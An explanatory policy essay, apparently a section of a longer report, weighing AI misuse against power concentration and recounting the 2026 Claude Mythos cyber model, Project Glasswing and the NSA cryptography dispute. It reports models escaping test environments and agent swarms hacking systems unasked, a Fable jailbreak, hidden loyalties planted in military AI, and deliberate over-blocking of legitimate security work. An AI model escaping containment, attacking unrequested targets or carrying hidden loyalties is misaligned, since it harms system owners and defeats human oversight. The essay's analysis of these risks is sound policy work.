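Suppose a million people could start an epidemic, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so in a given year, and ten governments and companies could seize power, each with a 1% chance. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one epidemic is about 9.5%, and the chance of at least one seizure of power is about 9.6%. The probabilities are almost the same, but the remedies are very different. Nobody knows which of the million people to watch, so the useful measures apply to everyone, such as filters on every model or checks on every DNA order.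 Courts, auditors and rivals can watch ten known organisations individually, though some may be strong enough to dismiss the people watching them.

Amodei lists the strong actors in order of concern. The Chinese Communist Party comes first because it combines advanced AI, autocracy and a surveillance state. Democracies with competitive AI are second, because the new tools might need so few people to operate them that leaders could get round the usual safeguards. Non-democratic countries that host large data centres are third, since they could seize the centres. AI companies come last. They have the models, the expertise and daily contact with millions of users, but lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

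In Davidson's hidden-loyalty scenario, a company could get around that last obstacle because its staff could corrupt the AI systems that an army buys. If this is feasible, companies belong higher on the list. The order matters because some of Amodei's remedies strengthen actors further down. He would deny China advanced chips and help democracies gain military superiority through AI, which would give more power to democratic governments and the companies that supply them. He acknowledges the danger, comparing AI-armed democracies to an immune system that could turn against the body.

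### Overreaction

Because there are so many possible attackers, fear of them could itself concentrate control. Amodei warns that an overreaction to bioterrorism could lead to "an autocratic surveillance state". He doesn't explain the steps, but a hypothetical example suggests how it could happen. Suppose one person in a million is a would-be attacker, and a monitoring system correctly flags 99% of attackers but also flags 1% of everyone else. In a country of 300 million people, it would flag 297 attackers and about three million innocent people, or roughly 10,000 for each attacker. A frightened government would then want to know much more about all of them. Amodei thinks the US government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the constitution, and AI could now sort through the recordings. The same system could also list people who disagree with the government.

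Barak sketches another route from an attack to concentrated control. Job losses turn the public against AI, and terrorists then use it in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and bars new models from general release, so that only AI companies and national security agencies have them. China begins a secret programme of its own, and one side comes to believe it has a temporary lead and strikes first. Barak calls this kind of combination a "hot mess" and guesses it is the most likely way for things to go badly wrong. The later steps are very speculative, but the earlier ones show how an attack too small to count in a forecast of catastrophes could still lead to one. Separate estimates for misuse and concentrated control would leave out this possibility.

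Barak also proposes a narrower kind of surveillance, in which AI systems monitor how people use AI. Some AI services keep no record of what customers do, which could hide work on a weapon. The monitoring would have strict rules on what the systems may report, limits on how long they keep data, and no access for human staff. A North Korean intelligence officer has little to lose if an American model only refuses to help, but the risk of exposure might deter the officer from trying. Such monitoring is far less intrusive than recording the streets, but a government that could change its rules would have a surveillance system ready to use.

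### Whether defenders can keep up

Barak agrees with Amodei that cyberattacks are easier to defend against than biological ones, and explains why in more detail. Software companies earn more from new features than from security, and many hospitals and city halls can't afford staff to install every update and watch their networks. If AI makes programming cheap, companies no longer have to choose between features and security, and small organisations could have AI agents monitor their networks around the clock. Barak accepts that attackers may adopt AI sooner, but expects defenders to gain more in the end. He would therefore put at least as much effort into helping defenders as into blocking attackers.

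This optimism depends on who has the best AI. Amodei notes that even if the technology favours neither side, other countries may be unable to defend themselves against the country with the most powerful AI. Barak similarly wants "good actors" to have far more computing power than bad ones. Someone would have to decide who the good actors are, so concentrated control remains a risk even where defence has the advantage.

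They disagree about how much to rely on restrictions inside the models to prevent biological misuse. Amodei expects these restrictions to remain the main defence until other technology improves. But in some models Anthropic's filters account for nearly 5% of the cost of answering users, which gives competitors a reason to drop theirs. He also supports compulsory screening of DNA orders, which US federal law did not require when he wrote. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

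Barak sees limits on models' answers about biology as one way to "buy time", because open models keep improving and will eventually give similar advice. He would use the time for earlier detection, faster vaccines, protective equipment and DNA screening. Amodei wants most of these too, so in practice they differ mainly on how long closed models can stay ahead of open ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that restrictions inside models can be the main defence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that harm depends on context that a model often lacks. A model asked for a persuasive email can't tell whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so they say email filters and secure browsers are better places to stop the theft. They would also defend against biological weapons outside the model, by screening purchases. But the email example doesn't apply very well to biology, because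 millions of people have innocent reasons to want a persuasive email, while very few need months of help building a dangerous virus.

### Control or distribution

Barak arranges policies on an axis from control to distribution. Measures at the control end include reserving frontier models for governments and trusted users, and restricting open models. Measures at the distribution end include wide access to AI and openness about how governments and AI companies use it. Fear of misuse favours control, while fear of concentrated power favours distribution. Barak expects neither extreme to work well. He would allow safety restrictions if they are narrow and address specific, measurable risks.

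That rule works only if someone can measure a risk before it does harm. The Hong trial took eight weeks and tested models that companies have since replaced. Concentrated control is even harder to measure, yet Barak wants laws now against using AI to surveil people or grab power. He could defend treating the risks differently by arguing that a needless limit on government surveillance does the public little harm, while a needless restriction on a model affects everyone who wants to use it.

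Barak would also rely on outside oversight more than on a model's own character. Anthropic trains Claude on a written set of values with a section on avoiding problematic concentrations of power. Barak shares the aim but thinks this approach is "doomed to fail" as a defence. A human official who suspects a power grab can read the news and talk to neighbours, but a model in a classified facility has only the information its users give it, and those users will press for versions that refuse less. Barak also doesn't want AI systems to decide for themselves when to leak secrets, as the intelligence contractor Edward Snowden did in 2013. The *PowerBench* results are another reason to doubt that a model's character is a reliable defence, since models usually gave some help to users who wanted to take power from others.

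He would use AI to inspect governments instead. An AI inspector could read every document, and it could be shown secrets that no human inspector could see, because its operators could erase its memory afterward. Courts, legislatures, journalists and ordinary citizens would also need strong models. The main weakness of this plan is that a president determined to seize power could refuse to let the inspector in. Amodei also wants oversight from outside the executive branch, including oversight of autonomous weapons, so the two approaches could work together.

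Barak and Amodei disagree more sharply about the economy. Barak thinks a permanent underclass is untenable as long as a country remains democratic, because voters in economic pain would force the government to act. Amodei, like Kulveit and colleagues, fears that voters will lose their influence once the economy no longer needs their work. He notes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was worth about 2% of US economic output, which would be $600 billion today, and that Elon Musk had already passed this with roughly $700 billion. These figures show how concentrated wealth has become before AI has had most of its economic effect, but they don't show that voters have lost their power to tax it.

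### How neglected is resilience?

Kapoor and Narayanan later founded a non-profit research organisation with the researcher Rishi Bommasani. They announced it in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which calls resilience "the most neglected component" of society's defences. Resilience here means the ability to cope with unexpected developments. The three expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they argue that aligning models or limiting their spread won't be enough. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already proposed that society adapt to AI as well as restrict what it can do.

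Neglect matters for the second question, where to put additional effort, because early money for a neglected problem often achieves more than late money for a crowded one. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* supports the claim of neglect and reports that spending on the institutions that have to absorb AI is a tiny fraction of spending on better AI. However, *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what the foundation calls societal resilience. The foundation may not have spent this money yet, and the sum may cover other causes. Even so, a thousandth of it would be $25 million, six times the size of the only public grant programme on power concentration that 80,000 Hours knew of in 2025.

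Resilience against attacks may therefore soon be much less neglected than resilience against concentrated control. A foundation can fund vaccine research and software repairs more easily than it can make a legislature more independent, and a foundation tied to an AI company is an awkward sponsor for the bodies that should oversee AI companies.

### The premises in dispute

| Pair | Premise in dispute | Evidence that would help |
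|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Barak | Voters keep their power even if the economy no longer needs their work | Whether tax and spending still follow voters' wishes as wages shrink as a share of income |
| Amodei and Kapoor and colleagues | One actor could gain a decisive lead before institutions adapt | Whether automated AI research widens the gap between developers |
| Barak and Kapoor and colleagues | Slow-changing institutions make society more stable | Whether governments adopt AI faster than the courts and legislatures that check them |
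| Amodei and the leaders who spoke to Axios | A lasting loss of freedom is worse than millions of deaths | Little, since this is mostly a moral judgement |

Barak recommends many of the same policies as Kapoor and colleagues, but they disagree about how institutions will respond to AI. Kapoor and colleagues expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI does, and see existing institutions as a source of stability, though they also want serious reforms. Barak worries that institutions will change at different speeds. He thinks Congress and the courts in the United States have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive. If that continues, slow change will hold back Congress and the courts more than the executive they oversee.

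### Amodei in September and November

By September 2026, Amodei was writing mostly about loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' wishes. In January he had called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must now slow down because AI has begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

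That scenario makes cyberattacks look more dangerous than they did in January. They still kill fewer people than a pandemic would, but damage on that scale would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study. The scenario doesn't show that Amodei has become less worried about seizures of power. His September list of AI's risks leaves them out, but it mentions loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption only as examples. In November, Amodei still insisted in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

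In June, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move too slowly for AI. His November essay proposes laws based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside AI companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. The speed limits could also reduce the risk of concentrated control, because his January argument relied on a leader using AI to pull further ahead. But an agreement to slow down could also protect today's leading companies. Barak had warned in July that a pause might stop others from catching up, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured countries that had already tested nuclear weapons.

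### Interested judges

Amodei runs one of the companies whose dangers he is ranking. Quartz observed that his January essay also reads as a positioning statement. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing essays by technology executives, believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he isn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). Karpf also argues that all of Amodei's September proposals benefit Anthropic.

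Karpf's main example is the plan to place independent evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but Karpf points out that bank supervisors have the government and heavy fines behind them. He argues that if the evaluators earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and if the company's backers pay them equally well, they aren't independent. He thinks they would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. In a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he recommends strict government regulation and liability instead, because a company that had to pay whenever its products hacked a website would slow down by itself.

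The best reply is that Anthropic has since accepted real costs. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company paused the general release of new frontier models on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported the same day that it had also delayed training. Both steps make it harder to dismiss Amodei's concern as marketing. But Anthropic took them voluntarily and can reverse them. A pause in general release also leaves the company with better models than the public has, which is one of the conditions Davidson associates with a seizure of power.

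Amodei has also moved towards Karpf on liability. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's view that new AI laws should not weaken companies' existing liability, and that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal government. Karpf still wants a tougher law, with penalties harsh enough to threaten a company's survival, while Amodei would hold companies responsible when they fail to take reasonable care.

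Mowshowitz sees another source of bias. Amodei has to believe that careful work can make AI's risks very small, because otherwise Anthropic's strategy would be hard to justify. This could lead him to understate all the risks without changing how he ranks them.

A personal interest is a reason to check an argument, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. It helps to ask which of a person's claims are inconvenient for them. Amodei supports limits on chip sales to China, which suit Anthropic because they hold back foreign competitors, but he also includes AI companies among the possible tyrants, which is inconvenient for Anthropic. Barak's case for wide access fits the business of OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had nearly a billion users when he wrote. Kapoor and colleagues called resilience neglected while launching an organisation to study it.

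The leaders who spoke to Axios have a more direct conflict of interest. Their companies help prevent biological and cyber misuse, but are also among those that could end up with concentrated control. The leaders' near-agreement that a pathogen is the greatest danger is therefore weak evidence that biological misuse is worse than concentrated control. It is better evidence that biological misuse is worse than cyberattacks, because the companies have the same protective role in both.

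## Cyber misuse and restricted access: Claude Mythos in 2026

Amodei and Barak rank cyberattacks below biological ones partly because they expect defenders to keep up with attackers. Events in 2026 provide some evidence on whether defenders can. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public, and gave it to about 50 organisations that look after important software. Over the next eight months, AI companies and the US government repeatedly had to decide who could use such models, and their decisions affected both the risk of cyberattacks and the concentration of control over AI.

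### What Mythos Preview could do

Someone attacking software usually finds a vulnerability, such as a place where a program accepts more data than its memory can hold, and then writes an exploit, an input designed to use that vulnerability to take control of the machine. Mythos Preview could do both, but the evidence that it was a large advance is much stronger for writing exploits.

Anthropic said in April that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, notes that one of them had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. The model also turned a set of flaws in Firefox into 181 working attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous best model. But the essay criticizes Anthropic for publishing only the successes, because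 without the number of false alarms, outsiders couldn't tell whether the model replaced skilled people or gave them more work.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that Claude Mythos had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read) and flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. That is a good false-alarm rate for such work, although it covers only flaws that the model considered serious.

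In June, the research group Epoch AI checked the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can write exploits. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Anthropic's researchers gave Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits as a main reason for restricting it. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say they were most concerned that the model could link several weaknesses into a complete attack.

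The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is less clear. At 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much computing power. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model was better than earlier tools.

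Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) more closely resemble a real attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from its predecessors, particularly in simulated attacks with many stages. Mythos was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks, although it succeeded in only three of ten attempts on the harder one. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* adds that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own. The most exposed targets in April were therefore organisations with weak defences.

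### Counting flaws and counting harm

Few AI-led attacks have been recorded so far, though defenders record only the attacks they notice. In 2025 Anthropic exposed a campaign in which hackers backed by the Chinese state used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to target about 30 organisations with little human direction. *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an analysis on the law and policy site Just Security, reports that the hackers used fairly simple tools and got into only a handful of the organisations. The campaign showed that attackers would hand most of an operation to AI, but its results were far from catastrophic.

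The number of known vulnerabilities has risen much faster. In November 2026 the French technology site Clubic reported that the year's total had passed 100,000, more than double the total for all of 2025 (*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

That steady share still means more exploited flaws when the total rises. At 1.4%, about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws would be exploited, compared with under 700 of the fewer than 50,000 flaws in 2025. But a rising total can also mean that software is getting safer, because flaws often enter the records when someone reports them so that others can fix them. The number of exploited flaws also doesn't show how much damage they caused, since one might have let attackers into a single server and another into a million.

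Just Security says that attackers have historically exploited 5% to 6% of discovered vulnerabilities, which is higher than 1.4%. The figures may differ because attackers sometimes take years to use a flaw, or because the counts require different proof. The lower figure would be good news only if both counts followed the same rules.

Anthropic's public record of the flaws its models have found shows how slowly they are being fixed. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the record's totals for 22 May. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, published by Infosecurity Magazine in November, reports later totals from a critical review by VulnCheck.

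| | 22 May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,083 |
| Of these, fixed | 97 | 217 |
| Share fixed | 6.1% | 4.3% |

In May Anthropic expected many more fixes soon, because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. By November that period had passed for the early reports, but the share of flaws fixed had fallen. The true share is probably higher, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Schneier had already found the May figures odd. The Schneier on Security post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* calls the lack of detail a big problem and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

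An unfixed flaw harms nobody until an attacker finds it, so the backlog measures how much damage other people could do once they have a similar model. Financial losses, closed hospitals and stolen records would be better measures of the damage so far. These counts include none of them, so the counts can't be converted into an expected loss and compared with the epidemic forecasts.

### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

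The optimistic argument is that any model that can find flaws for attackers can also find them for developers, who could scan every program before releasing it. Attackers with the same model would then find little that the developers had missed. Anthropic expects this to make software much safer eventually, but warns of a dangerous period first, in which AI finds old flaws faster than people repair them.

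The results from curl offer some support for the long-run half of this argument. Curl had been checked carefully for years, so even a very strong model found almost nothing in it, although sceptics cite the same results as evidence that Mythos is overrated. Firefox may be moving towards the same state. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions before with an earlier Claude model.

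Both programs have capable maintainers, but many other programs don't. Several volunteer maintainers told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Serious flaws took about two weeks to fix on average. By contrast, companies using Anthropic's tools on their own code fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, partly because they didn't have to wait for volunteers.

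A hypothetical example shows why the speed of repair matters. Suppose a widely used system has 1,000 serious flaws, and its defenders get a new model six months before attackers do. If they fix 20 flaws a month, 880 remain. If an attacker has an independent 1% chance of finding and exploiting each one, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.99^{880}$, or more than 99.9%. Doubling the head start to a year would still leave 760 flaws and hardly change that chance. But if the defenders fix 160 flaws a month, only 40 remain after six months, and the attacker's chance falls to 33%.

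Real defenders can do better than the example, because they can fix the worst flaws first and a flaw in one program doesn't always give an attacker access to the whole network. Anthropic recommends measures that work even when a patch is late, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping detailed logs. These measures probably help explain AISI's finding about well-defended networks.

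Old or unusual systems are the hardest to protect. Schools, hospitals and water companies often run software that nobody updates any more. The April essay on Schneier on Security points out that models are weakest on code unlike their training data, such as the software in medical devices and industrial machinery. An attacker who knows the field could still target these systems by supplying the expertise the model lacks and using the model for the rest.

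The evidence suggests that attackers have the better opportunity in the short run because the backlog is growing, while well-funded defenders should gain more over several years. Gains for other defenders are much less certain. Just Security predicts that many organisations that can't protect themselves will move to services run by a few large companies with early access to the best models. These organisations' networks would be safer, but more of the world's computing would depend on those companies.

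### From 50 organisations to 200

Anthropic responded to the dangerous period with Project Glasswing, which gave defenders access to Mythos Preview before anyone else. The founding partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Within weeks, however, at least one outside group had gained unauthorised access through one of Anthropic's suppliers, according to Just Security.

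OpenAI took a similar approach with Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that vets security researchers and organisations. OpenAI kept GPT-5.4-Cyber from the general public and later gave approved users a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions. The main difference was that the public could buy the ordinary GPT-5.5, while Anthropic at first offered no public version of Mythos.

The US government was involved from the start, and its position changed several times. In March, the Defense Department declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. After the April announcement, several agencies worked around the ban to test Mythos for defence. The administration reportedly resisted a plan to add 70 more organisations to Glasswing.

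On 2 June Anthropic expanded the project anyway, after what it called close collaboration with the government. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It said hundreds of thousands of organisations would eventually need such tools, so even 200 partners were a tiny fraction of that number.

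The same day, the administration published an executive order that set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", through which federal officials would screen selected frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Amodei wanted the government to do more, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he called for compulsory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

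### Release and recall in June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was built on the same model as Mythos, but passed requests about risky topics in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Existing Mythos users could move to the less restricted Mythos 5. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not have safeguards robust enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either.

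Anthropic dealt with this by blocking more than it needed to. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* quotes a product manager explaining that the company was being deliberately conservative and would block some legitimate security work. This reduced the danger but left ordinary defenders with a public version of Mythos that often wouldn't help them with security.

Fable 5 also switched models, without telling the user, when someone seemed to be distilling it, which means training a smaller model to copy its behaviour. This caused more anger than the visible switches. AI researchers objected that it could spoil their work without their knowledge. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible on 11 June. The episode matters for concentrated control because a company had secretly made its product worse for people who might build a competitor, and only public criticism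 made it stop hiding this.

The next day Amazon told senior White House officials about a jailbreak in Fable. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), the White House responded with export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos. Anthropic found it too difficult to separate foreign nationals from other users, so it withdrew both models entirely. The company described the order as a directive to suspend all access.

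The ban was temporary, and by November Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 to everyone and offered Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations. But in June, three days after a public launch, the US government had been able to cut off users of the models worldwide, including foreign companies that depended on them for their defences. It was acting on a warning from a company that sells its own AI services.

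The White House had far more power than Anthropic in this dispute. For two months organisations had lobbied Anthropic for access to Mythos, and the company had chosen which of them to protect first. Yet it couldn't keep its own product on sale once the White House objected. This supports Amodei's view that governments pose a greater danger of concentrating power than AI companies do. It is also evidence that Anthropic had not escaped outside control, though that is not very reassuring if the control belongs to one administration with a grievance against the company.

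### The November pause

Anthropic itself imposed the next restriction, the pause in general release, because Amodei said its misuse filters weren't good enough for more capable models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Anthropic had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it improved monitoring. Anthropic separately decided to delay training its next model by six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay.

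Pausing release gives the company an advantage over the public, but the limit on internal use partly offsets this because staff can't make full use of the model either. The outside evaluators that Amodei proposed in September now include the research groups METR and SecureBio, which have access similar to an employee's.

The pause came after a summer in which models from several companies escaped their test environments and in some cases hacked real systems. No person had asked for an attack, so these incidents weren't misuse, but they show that keeping a model inside a company doesn't guarantee it will stay out of other people's computers.

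### Was the time worth the control?

Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months. That would give Glasswing's partners a head start of roughly eight to 14 months from the April announcement. Open-weight models were also catching up, which further limited how long any restriction could work.

The partners used some of that time well, finding more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first month, and Microsoft and Oracle sped up their repairs. Nobody can say how many attacks this prevented, because we don't know what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos in April. Sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 came out without a cyber catastrophe. Epoch AI replies that the version of Mythos given to Glasswing partners was much better at writing exploits, and thinks that without far faster repairs, a wide release would probably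 have led to a large rise in successful attacks.

In the most careful case for restriction, Just Security argues that withholding Mythos could only buy time, but that the time is unusually valuable in cybersecurity because the same model can find a flaw and help repair it. Restricting a model that can design pathogens also buys time, but doesn't give defenders a comparable tool. Glasswing's success or failure is therefore a poor guide to whether restricted access would work in biology.

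The April essay on Schneier's blog also supports holding the model back but objects to who made the decision. A private company with a limited staff was choosing which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. If it overlooked the software in a hospital or a power grid, the harm would fall on people "who never had a say". The essay recommends independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures and funded access for academic researchers. None of these requires a general release, so they could make the decision easier to check without giving up much of the defenders' advantage.

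European allies had a similar complaint, asking why an American company should make decisions that affected their national security. Few foreign governments had access in the spring. The expansion in June partly addressed this objection, but the export controls ten days later gave allies a stronger reason to object, because a partner in Paris could now lose access even if Anthropic wanted to continue providing it.

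The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, published the sharpest criticism of restriction in an article on 29 June. The article argues that limiting access concentrates power in a few companies and US agencies and draws money and attention away from repairs. In the same period, the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the federal agency that helps defend civilian networks. The article also warns that officials could use safety rules to punish companies they dislike, and that countries worried about losing access to American models may turn to Chinese ones.

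The warning about political punishment is the strongest part of this criticism, because the administration had been in open conflict with Anthropic three months earlier. The conflict doesn't prove a political motive, since the jailbreak was a reason to act. But a public rule about when the government may withdraw a model, and quick court review of the decision, would have made the motive matter less.

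The claim that restriction diverts resources from repairs is weaker. Glasswing was a repair programme, and Anthropic paid for much of it because it wasn't releasing the model. The article doesn't show that anyone cut CISA's budget because Mythos was restricted. It concedes that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos and objects mainly to making it the long-term policy. The Stimson Center and Just Security hold similar views on that point.

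The restrictions of 2026 fall well short of extreme concentration as Stead and Hobbs define it, partly because Anthropic expected its lead to disappear within about a year. A lasting move by hospitals, schools and small governments to a few protected cloud services would be more serious, because they couldn't easily reverse it even after rival models appeared.

### What Mythos implies for coups

People on AI safety forums asked early on whether a model like Mythos would make a coup easier. One argument is that it could reduce the number of people needed for a coup. If an army relied on autonomous weapons, a small group with excellent hacking tools might disable some and take over others at a critical moment. Even if the army had no such weapons, the group could cut communications or payments while loyal officials tried to organise a response.

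This danger is real, but things outside the model still limit it. No country has yet automated its army, and AISI's tests suggest that Mythos Preview couldn't reliably break into well-defended systems by itself. Plotters would also have to govern afterwards, and although a cyberattack can stop a ministry from working, it doesn't make civil servants obey a new president.

Restricting access makes this route harder, since fewer plotters can get the model and defenders can repair important systems first. Glasswing may also help because engineers at AI companies and infrastructure providers now know one another, which could save time in an emergency. But restriction makes the company that controls access a more valuable target. Plotters could try to infiltrate it, pressure its leaders or win over the officials who can order a model withdrawn.

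Forum participants disagreed about how new this was. Some thought the public had permanently lost access to the best models. Others replied that companies had always kept stronger systems for themselves, and that OpenAI had initially withheld GPT-2, a far weaker model, in 2019 before publishing it in full. The GPT-2 case is a good reason to ask for evidence when a company calls its product too dangerous to sell. For Mythos, AISI and others did provide independent evidence that the ability was real.

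### Weaknesses in the mathematics

The dispute over cryptography in December 2026 extended restriction from the use of models to research done with them. Encryption protects messages and payments by relying on mathematical problems that computers can't solve in a reasonable time. If someone finds a shortcut, every system that relies on the same problem becomes weaker at once. The systems' owners can't fix this with an ordinary patch and have to move to a different kind of encryption, which large organisations normally expect to take years.

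On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of US national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The agency said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies also called for a faster move.

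The official statements gave different impressions of the danger. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that the NSA described "a significant threat" in its own notice, while three federal bodies said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if the weaknesses were serious in principle but very expensive to exploit.

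A day later the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit any later work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the request was already some weeks old and that nobody had publicly confirmed or denied it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) then reported that at least three companies, including Google to a lesser extent, had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress. The companies hadn't broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared that China might steal the work. It was unclear whether all the companies had paused.

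On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and both companies had promptly told the government. The weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the federal standards agency, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They are moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. They have restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods. The statement didn't mention a request to pause.

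The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for helping to found modern cryptography, had replied to the alarm a day earlier. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts that companies should be careful about when they disclose a dangerous discovery, to give defenders time to prepare. But Goldwasser distinguishes this from slowing the research itself. She argues that mathematical discoveries don't stay inside one country or a few companies, so a pause in America wouldn't stop an adversary from finding the same weakness. Encryption has also become trustworthy because many independent people have tried to break it. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

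Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports Goldwasser's point. If American researchers can make such findings within months of each other, a Chinese laboratory with a somewhat weaker model might soon do the same. A pause would then delay American knowledge of the danger more than the danger itself. The case for a pause is stronger if theft is the main worry, because research that nobody has done can't be stolen. Whether a pause makes sense therefore depends on how close rivals are, which the companies and the NSA may know but haven't said.

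Secrecy is also easier to justify here than it was for Mythos. Maintainers can often fix a software flaw within weeks, but switching to new encryption takes much longer and can't protect messages that a spy has already recorded. Publishing a way to break the old encryption now could do great damage before most organisations had switched. But the people who know how to break it have their own interests. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American systems, so it could benefit from a weakness that others didn't know about. Its public call to abandon the affected encryption is evidence that it put defence first this time, because every organisation that switches also protects itself against the NSA.

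The companies cite Goldwasser in support of continued research, but they are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial models from helping users develop attacks on widely used cryptography. This is in tension with her argument, because independent cryptographers need to develop such attacks to test whether a method is safe. If they can't use the best models for this, more of that testing will take place inside the companies and the government.

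VandeHei describes the NSA's wider role as something like "a secret regulatory regime". The agency examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei considers this smart and proactive, and he may well be right, since the NSA has expertise that no other federal agency can match. But Congress and the courts can't easily correct a decision they don't know about, and a company whose model is secretly rejected or pulled back can't appeal to public opinion.

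On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Outside cryptographers can't judge whether a pause would have been justified, because neither the agency nor the companies have said which algorithms are affected.

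## Open-weight models and the measurement of added risk

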